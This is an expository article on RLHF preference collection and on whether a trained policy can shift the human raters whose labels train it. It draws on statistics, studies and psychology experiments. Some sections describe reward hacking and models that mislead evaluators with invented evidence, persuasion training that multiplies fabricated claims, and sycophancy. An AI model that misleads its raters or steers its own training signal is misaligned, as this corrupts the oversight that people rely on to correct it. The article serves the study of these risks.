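# On-policy preference collection as a channel for steering human feedback in RLHF

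## How preference data is collected from the current model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model against a reward learned from human judgments of its outputs. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the usual procedure in 2022, and ChatGPT made RLHF famous. RLHF is now one part of a longer process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the training after pretraining into instruction tuning on example answers, preference tuning (which includes RLHF), and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Preference tuning covers what no program can check, such as tone, style and most of what people mean by helpfulness.

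The policy is the model being trained, which assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. A rater is a person who compares or scores model outputs to produce training data. In many pipelines, raters compare outputs of the current policy, and their choices determine how training changes it. The policy therefore determines what the raters read, and this loop could change the raters as well as the policy.

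### One round of RLHF

Each round starts with a model that can already follow instructions and a supply of prompts. The model samples its responses, so two responses to the same prompt usually differ. For Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers wrote the prompts themselves by chatting with the model about any text-based task. At each turn, the interface showed two responses, the worker picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. Workers also rated the strength of their preference. The researchers dropped comparisons with the weakest rating and treated the rest as binary choices.

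Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful but otherwise largely let them decide what "helpful" meant, so much of the standard behind the labels was the workers' own. They found that workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons.

The next step turns choices into a score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its main title with Lambert's book, present the usual tool, the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring y to y′ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

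p(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change these predictions, so comparisons can be used to infer only relative scores, not whether both responses were good or both were bad.

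The reward model is a model fitted to these comparisons. It is commonly a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. Writing y_w for the response the rater chose and y_l for the one the rater rejected, fitting means minimizing the average over all n comparisons of the loss

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is small when the reward model already scores the chosen response well above the rejected one. A label that contradicts the model's current scores has a much larger effect. The gradient on the score difference is about seven times as large when the chosen response is two points behind as when it is two points ahead.

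Then comes the policy update. The objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy π produces. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference model π_ref, usually the instruction-tuned model that training began with. The coefficient τ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is included because the reward model is imperfect, and an unconstrained policy will learn to produce responses that score well by exploiting its errors. How much the penalty restrains training varies. Bai and colleagues set the coefficient to 0.001 and typically saw divergences below 100, so the penalty came to less than a tenth of a reward point, and they thought it might be unnecessary.

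During this update, the policy generates many responses, and the reward model scores them without any person reading them. Reinforcement learning researchers call an algorithm "on-policy" when it learns from samples of the current policy, so the update can be on-policy even if every human label is a year old. On-policy *collection*, by contrast, means having human raters compare outputs sampled from the current policy.

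### Dropping the reward model

Some methods skip the explicit reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It rests on a piece of algebra that Liu and colleagues set out in full. For any given reward, the penalized objective above has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

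r(x, y) = τ · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + τ · log Z(x)

The term Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so subtracting one score from the other cancels it. Substituting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each rater choice in terms of the policy alone. DPO then fits the policy directly to the labels, using the same kind of loss that would otherwise fit a reward model.

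DPO keeps the reward, implicit in the ratio between the policy and the reference model, and the Bradley-Terry assumption about how raters choose. Its loss doesn't depend on which model wrote the responses or when they were labeled, so a developer can use an old public dataset or comparisons of last week's outputs. Whether the policy can affect its raters depends on which model wrote the responses they compare, and switching from a reward model to DPO doesn't change that.

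### From a fixed dataset to continual updating

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) defines the main options. In the offline version, the initial model writes all the responses, and the researchers collect every label and fit the reward model before optimizing the policy. The periodic version pauses after every 400 batches of 64 comparisons, retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the labels so far, and uses the new policy to write the responses for the next 400 batches. The online version adjusts both models after each batch of 64, so every batch comes from a slightly different policy.

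The purpose was to reduce the number of labels needed, and the best online variant needed fewer than a tenth as many as the offline one. But in these experiments the Google DeepMind team used a reward model instead of human raters to make the choices. The model was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. A simulator like this always gives the same pair the same choice probabilities, so the experiments exclude any change in the rater over time.

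Offline collection means gathering all comparisons before policy training starts. It is easy to confuse with fixed-distribution collection, in which a developer may keep collecting for months, but on outputs from a source that does not change with the policy, such as a frozen model. Raters gain months of experience this way, but the policy does not affect which outputs they see.

Most real pipelines collect preference data periodically. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that RLHF in production is rarely a single pass, since developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models. From here on, "round" means one cycle of sampling outputs, collecting comparisons, refitting the reward model and updating the policy.

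In an early example, Bai and colleagues collected their first 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from a model that had not yet been through RLHF. The next 52,000 came mostly from the same kind of model, but with an early reward model choosing among several candidate responses, typically 16. The last 22,000 came from RLHF policies, which the team replaced roughly every week for about five weeks. Each time, they mixed the new comparisons with the old, trained a new reward model and a new policy, and gave workers that policy to evaluate. They called this "iterated online RLHF", though they acknowledged that "online" usually means training one model continuously. They also kept several snapshots in the interface at once, because RLHF tends to make a policy's responses less varied.

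Two years later, Meta ran six rounds for its Llama 3 models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company deployed several models after each round and showed annotators responses from two different ones. Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data gathered up to that point, but used mainly the latest batches for DPO so that the training pairs would resemble the current policy's outputs. A first-round label could therefore still affect the reward model in round six, even if DPO no longer used it. Meta also made the prompts harder as the models improved, so the annotators' task changed along with the outputs.

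*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent production system that ran for longer and reached more people. Meta uses it to train the models behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team went through 15 versions, starting in January 2024, and after the public launch that July it deployed a new one about once a month until April 2025. Internal testers and, since the launch, the public chat with each version, and the team uses the logs from both to develop the next. Paid annotators rank pairs of responses by how engaging they are, some while reading finished conversations and some while chatting with a character live. The team trains Bradley-Terry reward models on these rankings, then applies fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Some of the ranked responses come from a pool of models or from prompts that ask for a rewrite, rather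 than directly from the newest policy. The public also supplies training signal, because the team selects training examples partly with classifiers that predict whether a user will keep chatting or leave a thumbs-up.

Practitioners use "on-policy" loosely. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, says that for preference data the term means outputs from the current family of models. The chapter describes a typical contract with a data vendor as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with the buyer hoping for visible improvement by week four or five. It also calls preference collection one of the most opaque parts of the pipeline. As of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected it. Outsiders therefore have to guess, in part, where most commercial systems fall between offline and online collection.

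### Why developers want fresh comparisons

On-policy data is meant to address a weakness of the reward model, which is trained on comparisons of responses from an earlier model. Optimization moves the policy towards responses that score higher than nearly all of those, where the reward model has few labels to learn from. Errors there matter more than errors elsewhere because the policy update makes high-scoring responses more likely even when the scores are wrong.

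Bai and colleagues divided their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, optimized policies against one and scored the results with the other. The two reward models gave similar scores at first, but as training continued, the one that the policy was optimized against gave higher scores. Part of the late gain in reward was therefore an artifact of which comparisons had been used to train that reward model. Better responses were also harder to tell apart. The final reward model predicted 74% of worker choices on the oldest data and 67% on data from the RLHF policies. To address this, they had the latest policy write the responses, so that new labels would cover the kinds of responses for which they had few.

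The same failure occurred in production. On user traffic, the reward model scored responses from version 12 of the Meta characters higher than the old version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. In the live test, measured engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attributed this to overfitting to the reward model and now aim for a win rate near 60%. They also found that reward models trained on earlier batches did little better than chance on later live-chat comparisons. The pipeline was already refreshing its data, so fresh comparisons seem to reduce the problem without removing it. Each new policy also needs its own comparisons, so somebody has to read its outputs.

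### One preference, many weeks of reading

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) distinguishes offline from online collection by which policy generates the responses. Offline, the responses come from the initial policy π₀. Online, the responses in round t come from the current policy π_t. In both cases, the labels come from the same distribution P*, which depends on the prompt and the responses but not on the round. In this notation, a policy can affect the labels only by changing which responses the annotator sees, not by changing the annotator.

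The fitting procedure makes the same assumption. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard model treats all annotators as sharing one preference mechanism. Researchers have relaxed this by giving each annotator a reliability parameter, or by letting reliability vary with the type of prompt. These changes account for differences between people and between topics, but they still treat each person as constant over time.

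Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer response A to response B in the first week, but only 50 of the same 100 do in the fifth week, after much reading. Fitting each week separately gives A a lead of 0.85 points in the first week and no lead in the fifth. Fitting the pooled data gives A a lead of 0.41, which doesn't describe the raters in either week. The change in the raters is easier to detect here because they see the same pair twice. When every week brings new responses, a change in the raters can look like a change in the quality of the outputs.

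Philosophers and alignment researchers have criticized the assumption that preferences are fixed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and volition as ways in which preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) adds that an AI system's own actions can be among the causes. These arguments mostly concern users and what they want from life. The issue for raters is narrower and concerns rater standards, which are the weights and thresholds a person applies when judging an output, such as how much a confident tone counts or how long an answer can be before it counts as padded.

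Talking to the current model may change what raters expect. In the Anthropic project, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data when the team reviewed them, and the team kept working with a selected group throughout the research. When Bai and colleagues later had workers compare models that had not been through RLHF, the ratings were closer together than in an earlier experiment. They attributed this mainly to a change in how they sampled responses, but also mentioned that the pool of workers or the workers' expectations might have changed, since by then the workers had mostly been talking to better, RLHF-trained models. They did not separate these explanations. If expectations did shift, the policy's own outputs contributed to the shift. It is an open question whether such a shift affects the learned reward, and whether training would then favor a policy that causes it.

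## Three ways a model can change the labels it is trained on

A policy can change its own training labels in two ways without changing the raters. Its outputs determine which pairs the raters compare, and an output can mislead a rater about its quality, for instance by citing evidence that doesn't exist. A policy may also change the raters themselves. Anthropic's team suspected that the outputs its crowdworkers had already read were affecting how they judged new ones.

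All three can produce the same pattern in the data, such as confident answers winning more often in the fifth round than in the first. Showing a rater the same pair in both rounds helps distinguish the three. A composition effect, which is a change in the labels caused by different items while rater standards stay the same, disappears when the items are the same. A misleading answer will probably mislead the rater both times, so the label stays the same. A change in the rater's standards can cause rater drift, which is a change over time in the label a rater would give to the same item.

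### Choosing which pairs raters compare

Suppose that raters prefer response A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time, and that these rates never change. What a policy learns from them can still depend on how often each response comes up. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyze this mainly for Identity Preference Optimization, a relative of DPO that doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. For a given prompt, its solution is

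π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(w(y) / τ)

where w(y) is the rate at which y beats a response drawn from the sampling distribution, counting a response as beating itself half the time. If the sampler produces A, B and C equally often, w is 0.60 for B and 0.57 for A. Starting from a reference model that produces all three equally often, training then favors B, even though raters prefer A to B. If the sampler produces A and B 45% of the time each and C only 10%, w is 0.555 for A and 0.495 for B, and training favors A.

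No set of Bradley-Terry scores fits these three rates. Chen and colleagues show that when the Bradley-Terry model does hold, sampling can't change the ranking, though it can change how strongly the policy favors the top responses. In that case, the ideal solution for some training objectives doesn't depend on sampling at all. Exam researchers rely on the same property. In *Paired Comparison Methods*, a chapter on how British exam boards compare their standards, Bramley (2007) explains that the estimated distance between two exam scripts doesn't depend on which other scripts judges compare them with. The choice of pairs therefore matters most when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, or when the reward model can't fit them everywhere at once.

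Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, work out the consequences for repeated rounds. They treat the process as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy, with parameters θ, is the leader. The reward model, with parameters φ, is the follower, and refits to human judgments of whatever the policy now produces. Call the refitted parameters φ*(θ). Write J for the objective of the policy update (average reward minus the KL penalty) and L for the reward model's loss. By the chain rule, a change in the policy affects J in two ways:

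dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ), where dφ*/dθ = −[∂²L/∂φ²]⁻¹ · ∂²L/∂φ∂θ

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second is the parameter-steering gradient. New outputs change the comparison data, the data moves the refitted reward model, and the new reward model scores the policy differently. Following both terms is equivalent to ordinary training against what Gauthier and colleagues call the effective reward:

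r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) + ⟨g, I(x, y)⟩

Here I(x, y) is the direction in which the reward model's parameters move if response y gets slightly more weight in the reward model's training data. The vector g is the direction that most increases the average score of the policy's outputs. Their inner product is positive when producing more responses like y would raise the policy's future scores.

This might look like an incentive to corrupt the reward model, but in their setting it mostly works the other way. For a squared-error loss, and with some approximations, the extra term becomes

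−(r(x, y) − U(x, y)) · ‖∇r(x, y)‖²

where U is true human utility and the gradient is with respect to φ. The term is negative wherever the reward model overrates a response, because raters who see the response will report its true utility and its score will fall. Standard RLHF algorithms leave the term out, so they push the policy toward overrated responses. Retraining corrects the scores there, but by then the policy has moved to another region that the reward model overrates. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure alignment collapse. Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization, adds an approximation of the missing term.

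In one toy experiment, the policy chose a point in a 50-dimensional space where only three dimensions affected human utility. The reward model was linear, so it couldn't represent the true utility, which had a sharp peak. Standard training moved the policy further along the other 47 dimensions while true utility fell, but the corrected version ended close to the peak. In a second experiment, the reward model was a small neural network with two layers of 32 units, and standard training again ended far from the optimum. Widening the layers to 256 units largely removed the problem, and keeping all past data instead of only the latest 50 samples also brought the policy near the optimum.

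The language model experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy for 500 steps, with one prompt per step. At each step, the policy wrote eight candidate responses, and training reinforced the one with the highest score, with or without the correction. Qwen3.5-9B then compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests for common falsehoods. Excluding ties, the policy trained with the correction beat the standard one 63.22% of the time when the correction was calculated from the true preferences, which no developer has. When the correction was estimated from successive reward models, the win rate was 54.63%, with 374 ties.

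A frozen copy of the Llama model replaced human raters in these experiments, with a utility based on the probability it assigned to each response. The researchers also trained only the last layer of the reward model, and limited reward models did worst in the toy runs. The results show that the loop can cause trouble in a small language model pipeline, but not how much trouble it causes in a large one.

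Throughout this work, human utility U is a fixed function of the prompt and the response, so it does not depend on the round or on the policy's earlier outputs. The correction works because raters reliably mark down a bad response once they see it. If reading such responses changed what raters reward, U would depend on θ, and the derivation would no longer show the direction of the extra term. Whether optimization would then favor changing the raters is a separate question.

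### Misleading a rater about one response

A rater with a few minutes per item judges how good a response looks, and training can widen the gap between how good it looks and how good it is. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect under a common RLHF setup in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In their question-answering task, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

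Across three setups, RLHF raised evaluators' approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. With a reward model built for the question-answering task, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the model's answers before RLHF and 65.1% after it on questions it got wrong both times. The trained model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and its programs were harder to read but still passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write. Each evaluator saw a question only once and didn't know which model had answered it, so the study measures how persuasive individual outputs were, not whether the evaluators' standards changed.

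The claim that ordinary RLHF produces this behavior has weaker support. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage. The policy could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and most of what it could learn was how to sound correct.

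They reran one of the setups with a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning, and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passage again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but reward still didn't rise at the expense of accuracy. So the original result seems to depend on more than the missing text. The original paper's first author told them that the reward model lacked the passage because human judges in earlier work hadn't had full access to it either.

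Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so their rerun doesn't change the finding that Wen's evaluators accepted more wrong answers. It does cast doubt on how often a well-built pipeline produces such answers. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in production systems trained on user feedback.

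*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes training Qwen3 models with a reward based only on how far they shifted a receiver's beliefs. With a stubborn receiver, the shift achieved by the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.37 to 0.86. On one test set, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. The incentive in RLHF is less extreme because a rater who notices a fabrication can choose the other response, but a rater who doesn't notice it rewards it in much the same way.

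### When earlier outputs affect the next judgment

Now consider a rater who isn't fooled about anything, but who has read several thousand confident answers since the project began. The standard Bradley-Terry model can't represent any effect of that reading. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, add the state of the rater, s:

p_s(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y | s) − r(x, y′ | s))

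The reward model in this setup is still the ordinary one, which does not take s as an input. It learns from the average of p_s over the states the raters were in when they chose. If nearly all the labels come from raters in one state, this reduces to the standard model. If the mix of states changes between rounds, the reward model's target changes too, even for the same prompts and responses.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters who work under sustained stress, or with distressing material, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. They propose an audit but present no data, and they note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, not preference ranking. Using s for what a rater has read from earlier policies extends their model to a cause they didn't study, though the equation works for either cause.

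A rater's state may affect the labels they give. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of behavioral research to argue that raters often construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations are salient. In two datasets of human ratings, they found that inconsistencies tended to go in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They expect this problem mainly on ambiguous or value-laden questions, and think preferences between clearly better and clearly worse responses are probably stable.

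Raters can also lose track of a choice they have just made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare AI responses and then justify their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the justification page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. Neither Wu nor Ghafouri and colleagues varied what people had read beforehand, so their results make an effect of exposure more plausible but don't demonstrate one.

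### Which changes cancel in a comparison

Some changes in a rater's state do not affect comparisons. Suppose reading many good answers makes a rater stricter, which lowers every response's score by c points. The rater's choice depends only on the difference between two scores, so c cancels, just as log Z(x) did in the DPO derivation.

Exam researchers consider this one of the method's main advantages. Bramley explains that only the relative merit of two scripts matters, not how good a judge thinks they are in absolute terms. A harsh judge and a lenient one can therefore agree on every pair. In *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) had 23 teachers and examiners compare geography essays. They write that a judge's bias is unimportant as long as the judges perceive differences in quality using shared criteria. They also list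 the assumption that the outcome of one judgment doesn't influence the others, which Bramley finds implausible for exam scripts because judges are likely to remember ones they have seen before.

So a rater's general severity cancels out, but a change in their criteria does not. Suppose a rater scores each response by a weighted sum of how confident its tone is and how accurate it is. One answer has tone 1 and accuracy 0, and the other has tone 0 and accuracy 0.5. The weight on accuracy stays at 1.

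| Rater's state | Score of the confident answer | Score of the accurate answer | Chance that the confident answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone weight 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Tone weight 0.2, and 1 point stricter on everything | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.43 |
| Tone weight 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.52 |

The extra strictness changes both scores but not the choice. Raising the tone weight from 0.2 to 0.6 makes the confident answer the slight favorite, though neither answer has changed.

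Changing the weight on an attribute by Δw changes the score difference between two responses by Δw times their difference on that attribute. If both responses sound equally confident, changing the weight on confident tone doesn't affect the score difference. A policy that always sounds equally confident would therefore produce pairs whose labels don't reflect the change. The change would show when raters compared those responses with ones from a less confident model.

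In practice, strictness may be less uniform than in the second row. A rater who has seen many polished answers might become less tolerant of factual errors or padding, which is a change in weights. A rater might also become less discriminating, so that all score differences shrink. If a one-point difference shrinks to half a point, the better response wins 62% of the time instead of 73%. The responses keep their order, but their fitted scores move closer together. A uniform change in strictness cancels out only in comparisons. When a rater scores single responses out of ten, any change in strictness directly affects the scores.

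The example also shows why a misled rater can be hard to distinguish from one whose standards have changed. If the tone weight stays at 0.2 but the confident answer misleads the rater into rating its accuracy at 0.4 when it is actually 0, the answer's score is again 0.6 and its chance of winning is again 0.52. The label alone can't separate the two cases, but telling the rater the correct answer could. The confident answer's chance of winning would fall back to 0.43 with the misled rater and stay at 0.52 with the rater who gives tone more weight.

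### Why more raters don't average out a shared shift

Differences between raters partly average out. If some lean toward confident answers and others lean away by as much, the effect on the average choice shrinks as labels accumulate. A lean in the same direction doesn't shrink. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the average choice probability as

p̄ = p₀ + f · δ

where p₀ is the probability without any shift, f is the fraction of labels that come from shifted raters, and δ is how much the shift changes their choices. The number of raters doesn't appear. In the tone example, δ is about 0.10. If half the labels come from raters with the higher tone weight, the average is about 0.475 instead of 0.43. With 1,000 independent labels for this pair, the standard error is about 0.016, and with 100,000 it is about 0.0016. More labels give a more precise estimate of 0.475, and they bring it no closer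 to 0.43.

This holds even if raters choose independently. Correlation between them causes a further problem, because raters who share a vendor, a schedule and a set of guidelines may tend to err together, and then each additional rater adds less information. For clusters of n raters with a correlation of ρ within each cluster, the usual correction divides the number of raters by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1, are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. The average shift stays the same size but becomes harder to detect, because the standard error with 48 independent labels is about 0.07, which is larger than the 0.05 shift in the example. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, since nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

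Reading a policy's outputs could plausibly shift raters' standards in the same direction, because everyone on the project reads outputs from the same model or a few versions of it. Raters might also react differently, with one getting used to a confident tone while another gets tired of it. But if their standards do shift together, they will keep agreeing with one another, and a check on agreement won't reveal the change. The statistics that exam researchers use to find unreliable judges have the same weakness, because they flag judges whose decisions don't fit a scale built from all the judges' decisions.

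A modest shift in the labels can then become a large shift in the policy. In the tone example, the higher weight moves the score difference by 0.4 points. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often, all raters have shifted, and the penalty coefficient τ is 0.1, the confident answer goes from about 5% of the ideal policy's responses to about 73%. Its chance of winning a comparison rises by only nine or ten points. Real training stops short of the ideal policy, and a reward model that has to fit many pairs won't fit this one exactly, so the actual change could be much smaller.

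*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this result. Under weak optimization, a trait becomes more common if responses that have it receive higher rewards on average than responses to the same prompt that lack it. The effect is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often the original policy shows the trait, so traits that the policy almost never or almost always shows are amplified little. The paper studies sycophancy, defined as agreement with a user's false belief, and traces it to a bias in the raters' preferences. The theorem takes the learned reward as given, so the same bias would have the same effect whether raters had it when they were hired or picked it up from the model's earlier outputs.

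Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it predicts the raters' choices on pairs held out from training, but this check can miss substantial changes to the labels. Wu reversed some of the labels in a public dataset of Anthropic's comparisons and trained reward models on the result. Reversing a random 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. At 30%, reversing the labels on the most clear-cut pairs left the reward signal largely intact, while reversing those on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. A small change in a rater's weights mostly affects close pairs, like the one in the tone example. Wu could compare the results against the original labels, but a developer whose test pairs come from the same weeks as the training pairs has the drift in both. A reward model that has learned the drift will therefore predict the test labels better.

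## Experiments on how exposure shifts human standards

Psychologists have tested whether exposure changes standards by varying the mix of items that some people see, holding it steady for others, and comparing how the two groups judge similar items. They have used colored dots, faces, research proposals and medical images, mostly in sessions of about an hour or less. These experiments are the best causal evidence that the items people have already seen affect how they judge the next one. It is less clear how much of this evidence applies to RLHF raters, because the tasks differ from preference comparison in several ways.

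### When blue dots become rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, for half a second each. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and students pressed a key to say whether each one was blue. The analysis included 21 students. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. One group kept seeing that mix, while for the other group the share of blue dots fell in steps to 6% at dot 351 and stayed there.

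Students who kept seeing the balanced mix called a given color blue about as often in the last 200 trials as in the first 200. Students for whom blue became rare started calling some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The researchers named this effect prevalence-induced concept change, in which people expand a concept to include borderline cases as examples of it become rarer. Both groups made the same number of judgments, so practice or fatigue alone can't explain the shift.

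The effect was hard to remove. It appeared even in students who knew in advance that blue dots would become less common, and a sudden drop to 6% produced about the same shift as a gradual one. Levari and colleagues also asked some students to answer consistently, and offered some of those students $10 if they were among the five most consistent. The instruction alone didn't reduce the effect. In students who got both the instruction and the offer, the estimated effect was about 30% smaller than in students who got neither, but still clearly present. When the researchers instead raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, students called fewer borderline dots blue, so the shift can happen in either direction.

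The same shift occurred with more complex material. In a study of 48 students, threatening faces became rare for half of them, and those students began to see more neutral faces as threatening. Another 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. For half of them, the share of proposals that earlier raters had found unethical fell from a third to about 4%. These students then rejected more of the ambiguous proposals, while those who kept seeing the original mix did not. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give participants a plant, describe it as a remedy for itching, and record what happened when it caused itching instead. The proposal study is the closest of these to rating text, though the proposals averaged only about 25 words. Students received no feedback in any of these studies, and there was no objectively correct answer.

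### Feedback reverses the shift

Older research on rare targets had found the opposite. People who look for weapons in X-rays of luggage, or for tumors in medical scans, miss a larger share of them when they are rare. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect, and usually describe it with signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell targets from other items (d′) from how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target (the criterion, c). If H is the share of targets that the person reports, and A is the share of other items that the person wrongly reports as targets, then

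d′ = z(H) − z(A) and c = −(z(H) + z(A)) / 2

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations. Someone who reports 84% of targets and 16% of non-targets has a d′ of about 2 and a criterion of 0. If that person becomes stricter and reports 69% and 7%, d′ is still about 2, but the criterion rises to about 0.5. The person can tell the items apart as well as before, but now misses nearly twice as many targets.

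*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while d′ didn't change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may indicate publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects had usable data. The average may therefore be too high, but the direction of the shift is hardly in doubt.

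Rare targets made people stricter in the search studies and more lenient with the dots. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed that feedback could account for the difference. People recruited online judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without it. In each half, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200. After the drop, the 51 people in the analysis called more borderline dots blue without feedback and fewer with it. The interaction between feedback and prevalence was very large (χ² = 1268 with one degree of freedom, p < .001). In an earlier pilot, the shift was 0.6 standard deviations without feedback and 1.2 in the opposite direction with it.

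In a second experiment, 48 people sorted rounded shapes from bumpy ones, with feedback in one half and without it in the other. Everyone became stricter with feedback. Without it, people became more lenient only if they did that half first. Those who did the feedback half first kept the strict criterion they had learned there.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people track different things in the two conditions. Without feedback, people can notice only their own answers. After a long run of "not blue", they may feel they have become too strict and start calling borderline dots blue. With feedback, they notice their errors. When nine dots in ten aren't blue, most errors are wrong "blue" answers, so the natural correction is to say "blue" less often. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments didn't measure what people were tracking.

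Preference raters mostly work without this kind of feedback, because usually nobody knows the right answer. But a data vendor provides some if it scores raters on items with agreed answers and tells them the results. Which way raters' standards move could then depend on the vendor's quality control as well as on the policy.

### Contrast and assimilation

In a contrast effect, judgments move away from what has been common, so a borderline dot looks bluer after a long run of purple ones. In assimilation, judgments move toward what has been common, so the same dot would look more purple. The low-prevalence effect has the same direction as assimilation, since people put borderline items in the common category, but they may do so only because they have learned that the rare category is unlikely.

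There are two classic accounts of contrast. In Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, people judge each item by its distance from a weighted average of what they have experienced. After many purple dots, that average is more purple, so a dot in the middle looks bluer than before. Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory says that the spread and ranking of the items matter too. In its simplest form, the judgment of an item is

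J = w · R + (1 − w) · F

where R is the item's position between the lowest and highest values in the set, F is the share of recent items that rank below it, and w sets the balance between the two. Take a dot exactly halfway between purple and blue, with w at 0.5. When blue and purple dots are equally common, R and F are both 0.5, and so is J. When only 6% of dots are blue, R is still 0.5, but the dot is now bluer than 94% of the others, so J rises to 0.72.

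The theory also predicts that the effect should disappear if the few remaining blue dots are much bluer than before, because the halfway dot then falls lower in the range, which offsets its higher rank. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) reports that Levari tested this in 2022 and that widening the range in this way reduced or eliminated the effect. If the same holds for raters, a few extreme outputs could have a disproportionate effect on their standards. A rater who occasionally sees a terrible answer from an old snapshot of the policy might judge mediocre answers more kindly than one who sees only answers from the latest version.

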